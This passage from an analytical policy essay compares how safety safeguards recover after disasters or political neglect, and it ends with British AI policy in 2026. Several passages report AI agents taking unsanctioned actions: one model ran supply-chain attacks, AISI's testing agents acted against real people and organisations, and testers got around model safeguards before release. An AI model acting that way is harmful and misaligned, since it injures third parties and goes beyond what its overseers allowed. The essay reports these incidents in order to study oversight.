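Successive British governments had received warnings about this danger. After a fatal fire in a Scottish tower block in 1999, a committee of MPs recommended that cladding on tall buildings should either not burn or pass a full-scale test. In 2001 the Labour government commissioned tests in which panels like Grenfell's burned violently, but it neither published the results nor tightened the rules. In 2009 six people died in a fire at Lakanal House in south London. In 2013 the coroner asked ministers in the new coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats to make the official fire safety guidance clearer. The minister responsible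 promised new guidance by 2017, but it had not appeared when Grenfell burned.

Deregulation made it harder for officials to propose stricter fire rules. From 2011, before a department could add costs to business through a new rule, it had to cut at least as much cost from existing rules. The government later doubled and then tripled this requirement. The effect resembles the nondecision-making that Bachrach and Baratz described, because the department never had to reject a serious proposal in public.

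A group of MPs and peers from several parties, advised by fire safety experts, repeatedly urged ministers to update the guidance and encourage sprinklers. Unlike Germany's Greens, its members did not gain or lose many votes over the outcome. Its proposal was reasonable, but no minister suffered politically for ignoring it.

After the fire, the government asked Judith Hackitt, an engineer and former head of the workplace safety regulator, to review building regulations. She published her final report in May 2018, and that December ministers banned combustible materials from the outer walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres tall. The larger reform, the Building Safety Act, became law in April 2022, four years and ten months after the fire.

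The act created a Building Safety Regulator. Developers of tall residential buildings now need its approval before they start construction and again before people move in. AISI has no comparable power to stop a dangerous AI model before it reaches the public. The act is evidence that recovery from a quiet demotion can produce strong laws.

Arguments over who should pay for repairs caused part of the delay. Hundreds of thousands of people had bought flats in buildings with dangerous walls. Two Conservative MPs led a campaign to stop building owners from passing the cost to residents, and Labour backed them against the government. The dispute split the governing party more than it separated the two main parties, so the costs were hard to divide even without partisan opposition. Brexit, a general election and the pandemic also took up ministers' time.

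In its final report, published in September 2024, the public inquiry described the fire as the culmination of decades of failure by central government and others responsible for the construction industry. It found systematic dishonesty among companies that made and sold the cladding and insulation. It also found that in the years after Lakanal House, the government's deregulation programme so dominated the department's thinking that officials ignored or delayed even matters that affected people's lives.

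By then Parliament had already passed the main law. The inquiry judged that responsibility for construction was still divided among too many bodies and recommended a single regulator, a recommendation the new Labour government accepted in February 2025. A government that legislates before a full investigation is finished may have to return to the subject, but if it waits, it may miss its chance to pass a law.

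### Comparing the cases

| Shock | Parties beforehand | Prepared proposal | Champion | Main result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US mass shootings, 1989–2014 | Opposed | Yes, on both sides | Both sides, but stronger for gun rights | More laws loosening restrictions in Republican states, no clear change in Democratic ones | Within a year |
| Fukushima, Germany | Opposed | Yes, the 2002 phase-out | Greens and Social Democrats | All nuclear plants to close by 2022 | Under 4 months |
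| Fukushima, Britain | Mostly agreed | No | No major party | Modest safety improvements, same nuclear policy | 6 months for the review |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Agreed | No | None before the crashes | Closer supervision of manufacturers | 26 months from the first crash |
| Grenfell Tower | Agreed | In part | A small cross-party group without much influence | New regulator with power to stop construction | 4 years 10 months |

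Laws changed faster after a shock where the parties had been fighting, but in the gun study the changes went against what safety advocates wanted. The laws passed after the 737 MAX crashes and the Grenfell fire tightened safety rules and met little partisan resistance, but they took years. In both fields, an earlier disaster had not led to reform. The guidance was not rewritten after six people died at Lakanal House, and the 737 MAX was not grounded after 189 people died off Indonesia. A country that has quietly made AI safety a lower priority might also need more than one warning before it acts.

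There are too few cases to say how much each factor matters. A prepared proposal seems to save time, and Germany had both that and a strong champion. But that champion also had public support, so polarization alone can't explain Germany's speed. Germany and Britain were also responding to a foreign accident, unlike a country investigating deaths at home.

People also remember disasters that led to famous laws more readily than those that led to nothing. Because this comparison mostly uses cases chosen after the event, it will tend to overestimate how often shocks bring reform. The gun study is less prone to this error because it counted every mass shooting it could find, including the many that changed no law. The 12-country study of Fukushima also included countries where policy stayed the same.

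The aviation and building disasters differ from AI incidents most in the number of deaths. Grieving families gave the reforms that followed a moral authority that legislators found hard to resist, whereas most AI incidents have not involved deaths. Three Mile Island is a closer match because it killed nobody at the time and its harm was hard to see. Congress did little after the accident, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants to improve their control rooms, operator training and emergency plans. It could do so because Congress had given it those powers five years earlier.

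## How long safeguards last when one party owns them

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still had its powers when it needed them after Three Mile Island, but a safety institute that one party creates over the other's objections may lose its powers before it needs them. If the next government is likely to repeal the safeguards a champion wins, having a champion is worth much less than the German nuclear case suggests.

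### American programmes after the majority changes

Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) examined every US federal domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003 in *After Enactment*. They expected a Congress to be most likely to end, cut or restructure inherited programmes when its party make-up differed a lot from that of the Congress that had passed them.

The data supported them, which agrees with Lewis's findings on American agencies but not with Greasley and Hanretty's on British public bodies. The study covered 2,059 programmes, and Good Authority's *The policy consequences of the 2010 election* summarises the size of the effects. When the party that held the majority at a programme's creation lost 10 percent of its seats across both chambers, the programme became twice as likely to end. When that party gained 10 percent, the programme became 80 percent less likely to end. Spending changed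 much less, falling by 0.1 percent after the loss and rising by 0.6 percent after the gain.

The doubling starts from a low base. Eric Patashnik, who wrote *Reforms at Risk*, told the Niskanen Center that programmes are most vulnerable in their first decade, when each has a 4 to 5 percent chance per year of dying or changing form. Over ten years, that amounts to a 34 to 40 percent chance, and only some of the affected programmes die outright. If a programme's yearly risk of death were 1 percent, its chance of dying within a decade would be about 10 percent. Doubling the yearly risk would raise that to 18 percent, so most programmes would still survive a Congress that had turned against their founders.

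An AI institute that the parties had fought over would probably face more risk than the average American programme. The study links each programme to the party that held the majority, so a law with near-unanimous support counts the same as one passed on a party-line vote. The average programme decides few elections, and new majorities have seldom promised voters that they would abolish it.

### Australia's carbon price

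Australia's carbon price shows what can happen to a law when the opposition does promise to abolish it. Before the 2010 election, Julia Gillard, the Labor prime minister, said there would be no carbon tax under her government. She then lost her majority and needed the support of the Greens, who wanted a carbon price. The lower house passed the scheme by 74 votes to 72. From July 2012, it charged several hundred of the largest polluters 23 Australian dollars per tonne of greenhouse gas and covered about 60 percent of the country's emissions.

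Tony Abbott, leader of Australia's conservative opposition, campaigned to "axe the tax" and won the September 2013 election. The Senate voted to repeal the carbon price in July 2014, two years after it took effect and a year before a planned move to emissions trading. Companies had known since the law passed that it might not last, so they had little reason to build new plants that would pay off only if the carbon price survived.

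A benefit protects a policy only if it is hard to repeal the policy without also removing the benefit. Labor had tried to create defenders for the carbon price by spending much of the revenue on tax cuts and higher pensions, but Abbott promised to abolish the carbon price and let households keep most of that money.

Abbott could not abolish the Climate Change Authority, which advises the government, or the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, which invests in clean energy. Both were established by law, and he needed the votes of a small party led by the mining businessman Clive Palmer. The party supported repealing the carbon price but refused to close either body. The authority lost most of its staff, but it still existed when Labor returned to power in 2022.

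Labor built on a conservative policy instead of bringing back its own old scheme. In 2016 the conservatives had introduced a "safeguard mechanism", which set emissions limits for the largest industrial sites. The limits were so loose that the sites' total emissions rose. In March 2023, ten months after taking office, Labor passed a law with the Greens to tighten the limits. Most now fall by 4.9 percent a year until 2030, and a site that exceeds its limit has to buy credits. Labor could move quickly because its opponents had already built the legal framework.

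This was a poor recovery by the three measures of recoverability. The stronger limits came nine years after the repeal and cover a little over a quarter of national emissions, less than half the share that the carbon price covered. It is not yet clear whether they will last, because the conservatives, who voted against them, have not governed since. An AI safety movement might still learn from Labor's method. If a hostile government replaces a testing law with a weak voluntary code, the quickest way to restore the safeguard could be to make the code binding.

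### The American consumer bureau

Supporters of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) expected attacks and tried to design an agency that could survive them. Congress created the bureau after the financial crisis, through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, to police products such as mortgages and credit cards. Only three Republicans in each chamber voted for the act.

Most American agencies need Congress to approve their budgets every year. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026) explains that the CFPB instead gets its money from the Federal Reserve, the central bank. The Federal Reserve must transfer the amount the director decides the bureau needs, up to a legal limit. The law also gave the director a five-year term and let the president dismiss the director only for serious failings.

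This arrangement protected the bureau from Congress but not from its own director. Its funding requests rose and fell as its leadership changed. In early 2018, President Trump's acting director, Mick Mulvaney, requested no money for one quarter and had the bureau spend its reserves instead.

In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the director at will. The ruling removed one of the bureau's main protections, but it soon helped the bureau's supporters by letting Joe Biden replace Trump's director on his first day as president, in January 2021, instead of waiting almost three years for her term to end. By the 2024 budget year the bureau was requesting $729 million, the most in its history. Its powers and source of funding had survived the first hostile administration, so a friendly one could restore its work without a new law.

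The second hostile government did more damage. In February 2025 the CFPB's new acting director, Russell Vought, announced plans to cut the staff by 90 percent. The employees' union sued, and a federal judge blocked the plan. Vought then asked the courts to let him reduce the staff to 556, about a third of its size at the start of 2025. Cai (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Trump from enacting new plans to slash consumer watchdog* that an appeals court refused in June 2026 to let the cuts begin. According to National Law Review's *Court Pauses Litigation Over CFPB Workforce Reduction Plan* (2026), both sides then agreed to pause the case until the Senate confirmed a permanent director.

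In July 2025 Republicans in Congress also lowered that year's limit on the bureau's funding from $823 million to $446 million, using a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee had proposed a limit of zero, but the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, found that this went beyond what a budget bill could do.

The courts stopped the mass layoffs, but the bureau still lost staff and cut back its work. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a December 2026 report by GAO, Congress's auditor, found that 679 employees, almost 40 percent of the staff, had retired or left voluntarily between January 2025 and July 2026. The bureau had closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations of financial companies and dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases. It had started one new case since adopting its new priorities, compared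 with between 8 and 56 a year in earlier years.

The bureau's leaders call this a correction. They argue that their predecessors stretched the law, and that the bureau should concentrate on identifiable people who have lost money. National Law Review's *CFPB’s Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift* (2026) gives the example of Bilt, which agreed to pay more than $250,000 to over 2,000 customers without a long investigation. Voters who agree with the bureau's leaders would see a regulator under proper democratic control. But the bureau's founders wanted it to stay active whoever won elections, and by that standard their design failed.

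A law can therefore protect an institution's existence much better than its work. A judge can stop a minister from closing an AI testing institute that the law requires, but is unlikely to decide how hard the institute should try to break a model's safeguards unless the law sets specific tests and deadlines.

The bureau may recover again. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, which makes it hard for Republicans to pass a bill, approved by a House committee in September, that would put the bureau's funding under annual congressional control. But the president still chooses the director. The law firm Ballard Spahr's *The CFPB Has Retreated* (2026) gives 20 January 2029, when the next president takes office, as the date the bureau could regain its former stature. Mogilnicki and Bartholomew (2025), in *What's Next For CFPB After 'Big Beautiful' Funding Cuts*, thought a Democratic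 administration would have several ways to repair the funding. Replacing hundreds of experienced employees will probably take longer.

In the meantime, state officials and private lawyers can bring some of the cases that the bureau has dropped. A lawyer can sue a bank over an illegal fee, for example. AI testing has no comparable backup, because nobody outside an AI company can examine an unreleased model without the company's help.

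Even so, the bureau was worth creating. It has returned more than $21 billion to consumers since 2011, and no later government can take those refunds back. Some of a temporary AI institute's work would also last, including the software repairs it had helped make, its published testing methods and the training it had given people, but once it closed it could no longer detect dangerous models before release.

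### Britain's Climate Change Act

Unlike the carbon price and the consumer bureau, Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 began with support from both main parties. Gordon Brown's Labour government introduced it. The Conservative leader, David Cameron, wanted to improve his party's image and, according to Smith School's *Conservative's plan to scrap net zero target* (2025), had hugged a husky on a trip to the Arctic. The House of Commons passed the bill by 463 votes to 3.

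The act required Britain to cut its emissions to 80 percent below the 1990 level by 2050. The government must set emissions limits for five-year periods well in advance and explain how it will meet them. The act also created the Climate Change Committee, an expert body that advises the government and Parliament but does not make policy. The Conservatives took office in 2010 and kept the law. Theresa May's government tightened it in 2019 by legally requiring net zero emissions by 2050, according to *Tory leader pledges to scrap UK climate law* (Wallace, 2025).

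The act also let outsiders challenge neglect in court. Campaign groups sued the Conservative government over its plans for meeting the limits, and the High Court ruled against the government in 2022 and 2024. Ministers had to write new plans even though no large party had tried to bring them down over the issue. A law that required ministers to publish and carry out a plan for testing frontier AI models could likewise make it harder for them to quietly demote AI safety.

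On 2 October 2025 the Conservatives, by then in opposition, promised to repeal the act. Their briefing paper, *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025), blames the act for higher energy bills and the loss of industry. The party would replace it with a strategy that puts cheap energy first. It denies that this means giving up on climate change. May called the pledge a "catastrophic mistake" and said it "upends 17 years of consensus", according to Carbon Brief's *Badenoch backlash*.

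The 2008 agreement postponed most of the difficult choices. British MPs voted for a climate target 42 years away, and the arguments about boilers, cars and power lines came later. Energy prices then rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the Conservatives began losing voters to Reform UK, which opposes net zero. The 2008 agreement may partly have been what Jacobson and colleagues call a pseudo-consensus. An AI law that passed easily because it set out principles and postponed the difficult choices could divide the parties in the same way the first time a regulator delayed a popular product.

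The Climate Change Act is still in force. Ward (2025), in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*, notes that the Conservatives would repeal it if they won a majority at the next election, due by August 2029. The pledge may have some effect before then, because a company planning a power station has to consider whether the act's targets will survive.

The Climate Change Act has nevertheless lasted far longer than Australia's carbon price, and it has outlived two changes of governing party. Its broad support probably helped, but it was also easier to keep because it put duties on ministers, whereas companies had to pay the carbon price from its first year.

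### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple model can show when a cycle of repeal and restoration is better than silence from both parties. Its numbers are invented and are not a forecast for any country. Each year, a country without safeguards in force has some probability of restoring them, and a country with them has some probability of losing them.

Under silence, safeguards are restored only when a shock leads the government to act. A shock occurs in a given year with probability *s* and leads to action with probability *c*, so the yearly probability of restoration is *s × c*. Safeguards in force erode with probability *e*. Under polarization, the party that supports safeguards wins power and restores them with probability *u*, and the hostile party wins and repeals them with probability *r*.

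The expected wait for restoration is one divided by its yearly probability. The long-run share of time in force follows from the fact that, over a long period, safeguards must disappear as often as they return. If they are in force for a share *P* of the time, losses occur at a rate of *P* × loss, and restorations at a rate of (1 − *P*) × restoration. Setting the two equal gives:

*P* = restoration ÷ (restoration + loss)

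Suppose a shock comes every two years on average (*s* = 0.5) and erosion has a probability of 0.1. Under polarization, let *u* be 0.125 and *r* be 0.15.

| | Yearly chance of restoration | Yearly chance of loss | Share of time in force | Expected wait for restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarization | 0.125 | 0.15 | 45% | 8 years |
| Silence, *c* = 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 67% | 5 years |
| Silence, *c* = 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% | 10 years |
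| Silence, *c* = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 33% | 20 years |

If four shocks in ten produce action, silence is better on both measures. If only one in ten does, polarization is better on both.

When *c* is between one sixth and one quarter, polarization restores safeguards sooner, but silence keeps them in force for more of the time. The waits for restoration are equal when *c* is one quarter, because 0.5 × ¼ is 0.125. The shares of time in force are equal when *c* is one sixth, because restoration is then five sixths as likely as loss in both systems. Someone who expects a catastrophe soon after the safeguards disappear would care more about the wait, while someone who thinks it could come in any year would care more about the share.

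So the choice depends heavily on how often a warning leads to action when both parties are silent, and nobody has measured that for AI. British tower blocks had fatal fires in 1999, 2009 and 2017, and only the last led to a major reform, which would put that rate, *c*, at about a third. But people study that history because it ended in reform, so the true figure for neglected problems is probably lower. The waits under polarization vary too. Australia took nine years to restore part of its carbon policy, while the consumer bureau waited about three years for a supportive director after Mulvaney took over.

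The model omits several things that could change the result. One is that shocks also change policy in polarized systems, as Fukushima did in Germany and mass shootings did in American states. Suppose shocks raise both *u* and *r* by 0.05, because each party uses them for its own purposes. The wait under polarization falls from eight years to less than six, but the share of time in force rises only from 45 to 47 percent. Shocks that help only one party would matter much more.

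Safeguards can also be partly in force. The consumer bureau still exists in law and has a budget and about 1,000 staff, but it has nearly stopped bringing cases, so it doesn't fit the model well. The model also doesn't distinguish between a strong law and one whose terms the industry chose. A country can move from one system to the other, as Britain may be doing on climate change.

The most serious omission for AI may be the unit of time. Only three months passed between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and the break-in at Hugging Face. If the next three years matter most, long-run averages are of little use to a government, and whether its safeguards are in force today matters a great deal. With the same invented numbers, a country with safeguards in force would have a 73 percent chance of keeping them without interruption for three years under silence, and a 61 percent chance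 under polarization. A country that has already lost them would have a 33 percent chance of restoring them at some point within three years under polarization. Under silence, that chance would be 49 percent if *c* is 0.4, but only 14 percent if *c* is 0.1.

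## Britain and Australia: recovery after a quiet demotion

Britain and Australia offer early evidence of how readily a government responds to a warning when no party is pressing it to act. Both gave binding AI rules lower priority before 2026 with little public dispute, and both had attacks on their public services in 2026. Their responses can show which parts of a safety policy return first, though two countries in a single year are too few to estimate how often such policies recover.

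### What Britain let slip

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, as the Bletchley summit ended. According to the government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute would test models before and after release and study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that until then only AI companies had tested the safety of new models, and that governments and companies had now agreed to test them together before release. The agreement was voluntary, and Sunak had said the week before that Britain would not rush to regulate.

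Labour went further at the 2024 election. Its manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the new government repeated the idea in its first legislative programme that July. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (December 2025) complained that ministers had still not introduced a bill, and put the delay down to "competing priorities". Nobody had renounced the promise, but other things kept coming first, which is how a quiet demotion usually looks from inside the governing party.

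The institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a few days after JD Vance's speech in Paris. Announcing the change in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that its scientists were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counted as bias. This narrowed the 2023 remit but kept the part about extreme risks. Kyle listed AI that could undermine human control among the institute's subjects, and in *Letter AI Security Institute* he told Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

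The institute's later work supports his view. In July 2025 it started an alignment research fund worth more than £15 million, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI reported on its blog that by February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million and was supporting 60 projects. Some of that money came from companies and charities, but a government that wanted to stop work on loss of control would hardly have organised the fund.

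So Britain's demotion was uneven, because the government kept the testers but dropped the promised law. This matters for judging the recovery, since AISI had little funding or staff to regain, and legal powers had only been promised before the retreat. AISI had also outlasted the government that created it, as one would expect from Greasley and Hanretty's work on British public bodies.

### Was there really no champion?

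The parties held fairly similar positions in 2024. The Liberal Democrats wanted a regulatory framework covering every sector, and the Greens wanted a precautionary approach to AI's risks. The Conservatives preferred to wait, although their government had accepted early that year that every country would eventually need AI legislation. Reform UK's programme barely mentioned the subject. No party proposed to close the institute or campaigned on it.

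Individual politicians kept pressing for regulation. Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill for an AI regulator in 2023 and again in 2025. By December 2025 the campaign group ControlAI had persuaded more than 100 MPs and peers from several parties to support binding rules on the most powerful systems. In a Commons debate that month, Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the science and technology committee, compared AI with the internet. She said governments had held back from regulating the internet to encourage innovation, and a few large companies had largely taken it over (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 10th December 2025*, 2025). A month later a peer asked the government to recognise superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at most mental work, as an extinction threat and to prevent its development in Britain (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*,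 2026).

The most formal pressure came from the Joint Committee on Human Rights in September 2026. Its 12 members were six Labour politicians, three Conservatives, two Liberal Democrats and a peer with no party, according to its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Its 20 recommendations included a duty of due diligence on companies that develop AI as well as those that use it, and ministers had two months to respond (Rijo, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, 2026). Some of the pressure on ministers came from the same few people, since the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, had introduced ControlAI's bill to ban superintelligence six days before the report came out.

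A champion has to gain or lose by the issue, and these campaigners mostly did not. A backbencher who spoke about superintelligence in an evening debate risked very little, and so did a minister who ignored the speech. The campaigners asked for a law and kept the subject in Hansard, but they could not make ignoring it politically damaging, so "no champion" is a fair description of the British parties before the summer of 2026.

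The Liberal Democrats then began to look like a possible champion. Their leader, Ed Davey, raised AI at Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* reported that Davey would use his conference speech later that month to propose a global treaty to pause work on superintelligent AI. An agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites would police the treaty. A conference speech is weak evidence of lasting commitment, especially from a party that set aside its opposition to nuclear power to enter government in 2010.

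### From Mythos to the party conferences

The first shock of 2026 barely moved British policy. Two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an MP asked about the merits of requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, replied a week later that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). That approach suits a single-purpose tool, such as software that reads X-rays, which a health regulator can check in the hospital that uses it. It is harder to apply to a general model that can find flaws in any operating system, because once someone uses the model for an attack, the regulator is too late to prevent it.

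In June a peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models before launch, including some that might yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had gone ahead with the release. The peer asked whether ministers would now give AISI the power to delay or prevent a launch. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models first. AISI could advise on a launch, but the company made the decision. The exchange, in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, does not establish how serious the remaining flaws were, and developers often repair what testers find.

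Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July, the month of the Hugging Face breach. He gave Narayan a seat at the cabinet table, with a post split between the Cabinet Office and the business department. In August Narayan made a conditional offer to legislate. On 4 September Onwurah wrote to ask him whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient and what rules governed incident reporting. In the letter, published by the House of Commons as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. Culpepper's account of quiet politics would predict such arrangements, because few people outside government and industry have the expertise that both want.

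Sobel introduced his bill four days later. It would criminalise developing systems able to override or evade human authorities and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The text, ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill*, also covers steps towards such systems. It counts automated AI research as a "precursor accelerant" and defines such research as AI that carries out a substantial part of AI research and development with some autonomy.

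*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers declined to back the ban but left room for narrower measures on national security. That made the bill's prospects poor. Its second reading, at which MPs debate the principle of a bill, was due on Friday 13 November. Backbench bills without government support come late in the queue on those Fridays, and one MP's objection can stop a bill that the House has had no time to debate. The measures Burnham announced on 30 November did not include a ban.

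Access to models became a public issue on 9 September. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of its public release. Both accounts can be true, and together they show how much AISI's work depends on each company's goodwill. On 28 September, more than three weeks after customers began using Astra, AISI published a finding that in simulations the model attempted unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

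Britain also did not sign the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", a declaration led by Finland that asked for AI to remain under human control and for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. More than 20 countries supported it, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, but the United States and China did not. Darren Jones, a former Labour cabinet minister, urged Burnham to sign, but said ministers would want to stay in step with Washington partly because AISI has special access to American models. Burnham, who was about to meet Donald Trump for the first time, said he wanted a "sweet spot" between doom-mongering and doing without guardrails.

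At Labour's conference soon afterwards, Burnham promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan, however, said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" at home. He said Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

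Lawyers disputed this. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said Narayan was overstating the position. A developer needs rights to its training material, which may be expensive, but one that trains without them will usually face a civil claim from the owners, not a prosecution. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over an image generator, it dropped the part of its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had happened in Britain. The case points to a bigger weakness in Narayan's argument. A rule that discourages training in Britain does nothing about the models that had alarmed British politicians that year, all of which came from American companies.

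In October, Britain produced technical work instead of legislation. On the 12th AISI set out the practices it thought frontier developers most urgently needed and how it would develop them with industry. MPs on the business committee had invited Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to a hearing on the 13th about whether the law should require developers to test their models independently and report serious incidents. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said the warnings of recent weeks had shown that Britain's policy framework was "not yet fit for the future".

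### Burnham's statement of 30 November

In the last week of November a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take some services offline. Over the weekend AISI sent Burnham a letter about where AI development was heading. On Monday 30 November he read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees.

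AISI's letter to Burnham is more careful than the headlines about it. AISI wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that the evidence suggested this was accelerating. It was "highly uncertain" how far the process would go and whether AI could eventually build better AI without people, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Despite this uncertainty, AISI believed that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, as quoted in LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. The letter was firmer about safety techniques. According to a passage quoted in the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, current techniques have significant limitations, and AISI knew of no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

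The main concern in the letter was automated AI research, which Sobel's bill had tried to restrict as a precursor. In September, the government had declined to back a ban on something that its own experts described in November as a possible route to losing control. The ban may still have been a bad idea, since a British offence would not apply to a laboratory in San Francisco.

Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, with himself in the chair, and four "guardrails" for an international agreement:

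- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Andy Burnham hopes the G20 will adopt his proposed AI safeguards as a "Manchester Compact" at its summit there on 27 and 28 November 2027. AISI would publish proposed technical standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*.

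10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* describes the domestic measures. The Budget had added £500 million to the £200 million from the last spending review. The money has to pay for AISI as well as cyber defences that use AI and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The government would pass its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and Burnham ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences.

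In the statement, Burnham asked AI developers to be transparent and responsible, and offered AISI's help in evaluating their models. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, told ITPro that Britain should not need the laboratories' permission and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country (*AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). Burnham's second guardrail would involve the kind of incident reporting that California already requires, but the agreement behind it is a year away and would still need national laws to bind companies.

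It will also be hard to get at the G20. The group usually works by consensus and includes the United States, whose president wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Burnham may lose US support if he insists on independent checks, and may have to accept a text with little in it to keep that support. He admitted to the committee that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit before acting.

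### Which parts came back

| | Before April 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | None for AISI, and no sign of Labour's promised bill | Still no binding duty on frontier developers to test models or report safety incidents |
| Money | £200 million from the last spending review | A further £500 million, shared with cyber defence and public services |
| Skilled staff | An established technical team | More work for the team, and reports of stress |
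| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary, with one company reported to have withheld a model |
| Political sponsor | A junior minister | The prime minister and a minister who attends cabinet |

Sponsorship and money recovered fastest. Burnham's statement came less than eight months after the announcement of Mythos Preview and a little over four months after OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face. Ministers moved quickly compared with the nearly five years it took to pass the main law after the Grenfell fire, but they have not yet tried to legislate, which is slower.

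The cyber bill does not require AI developers to show that their models are safe, though it is the measure most likely to be mistaken for a binding rule on AI companies. It tightens security duties for essential services such as hospitals and water companies, extends the rules to data centres and managed IT providers, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. An AI company that runs a data centre in Britain might therefore have to comply. The shocks did not produce the bill, because MPs had already reached its final Commons stages on 16 June, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Burnham's addition was an amendment that commits the government to review whether the rules should cover its own services.

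AISI's budget gives Britain more capacity than most countries have. An Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV implies that it spends roughly $80 million a year. In September, though, the Financial Times reported that concern about unsafe technology had put staff at AISI and at AI companies on sick leave with stress. The same month, a committee chair complained in a letter published by UK Parliament that AISI had left a July request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when MPs would be away.

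The institute also had a more serious failure. During a routine test of hacking ability, AISI's AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident, changed its security, and on 23 October published an investigation into why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a software supply-chain attack. In a country where one party wanted to close the institute, the incident would have strengthened that party's case. British ministers later gave the institute more work. This is some of the best evidence that quiet demotion leaves safety institutions easier to rebuild, because AISI could admit an embarrassing mistake without having to fight for its existence.

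It is much less certain that the recovery will last. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the cabinet and was now extremely relieved that he had. He has shown that he can change his mind, and a successor could change course too. The cabinet committee, Narayan's seat and AISI all exist at the prime minister's discretion, so a new government could undo every part of the recovery, except the money already spent, without asking Parliament to repeal anything.

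### Why British ministers moved when they did

Britain's change of prime minister in the middle of these events probably made the recovery easier without causing it. Burnham was free of his predecessor's choices and promoted Narayan within weeks, but he didn't arrive with a plan for AI. The Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, judged that the subject had seemed "largely peripheral" to him in July. In UnHerd, Tom Ough wrote that it had taken the attack on the benefits department and AISI's letter to get him "truly exercised" about it.

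The attack was certainly well timed. It hit a department that millions of people depend on, though Burnham said payments were continuing and there was no evidence that anyone had taken personal data. He blamed AI because of the speed and nature of the activity, but investigators had not identified the attacker. He also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, though that comparison partly depends on how readily victims suspect AI.

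Yet the attack can't explain everything in the statement. A Budget takes weeks to prepare, so ministers had probably settled the £500 million before the department's services went down. The promise about the G20 dates from Labour's conference. The attack probably explains the urgent tone and the reviews of government cyber defences. The attack fits the letter's argument less well, because hackers who use AI tools are a different problem from AI that its own developers can't control, and a government can do a great deal about the hackers without making progress on control.

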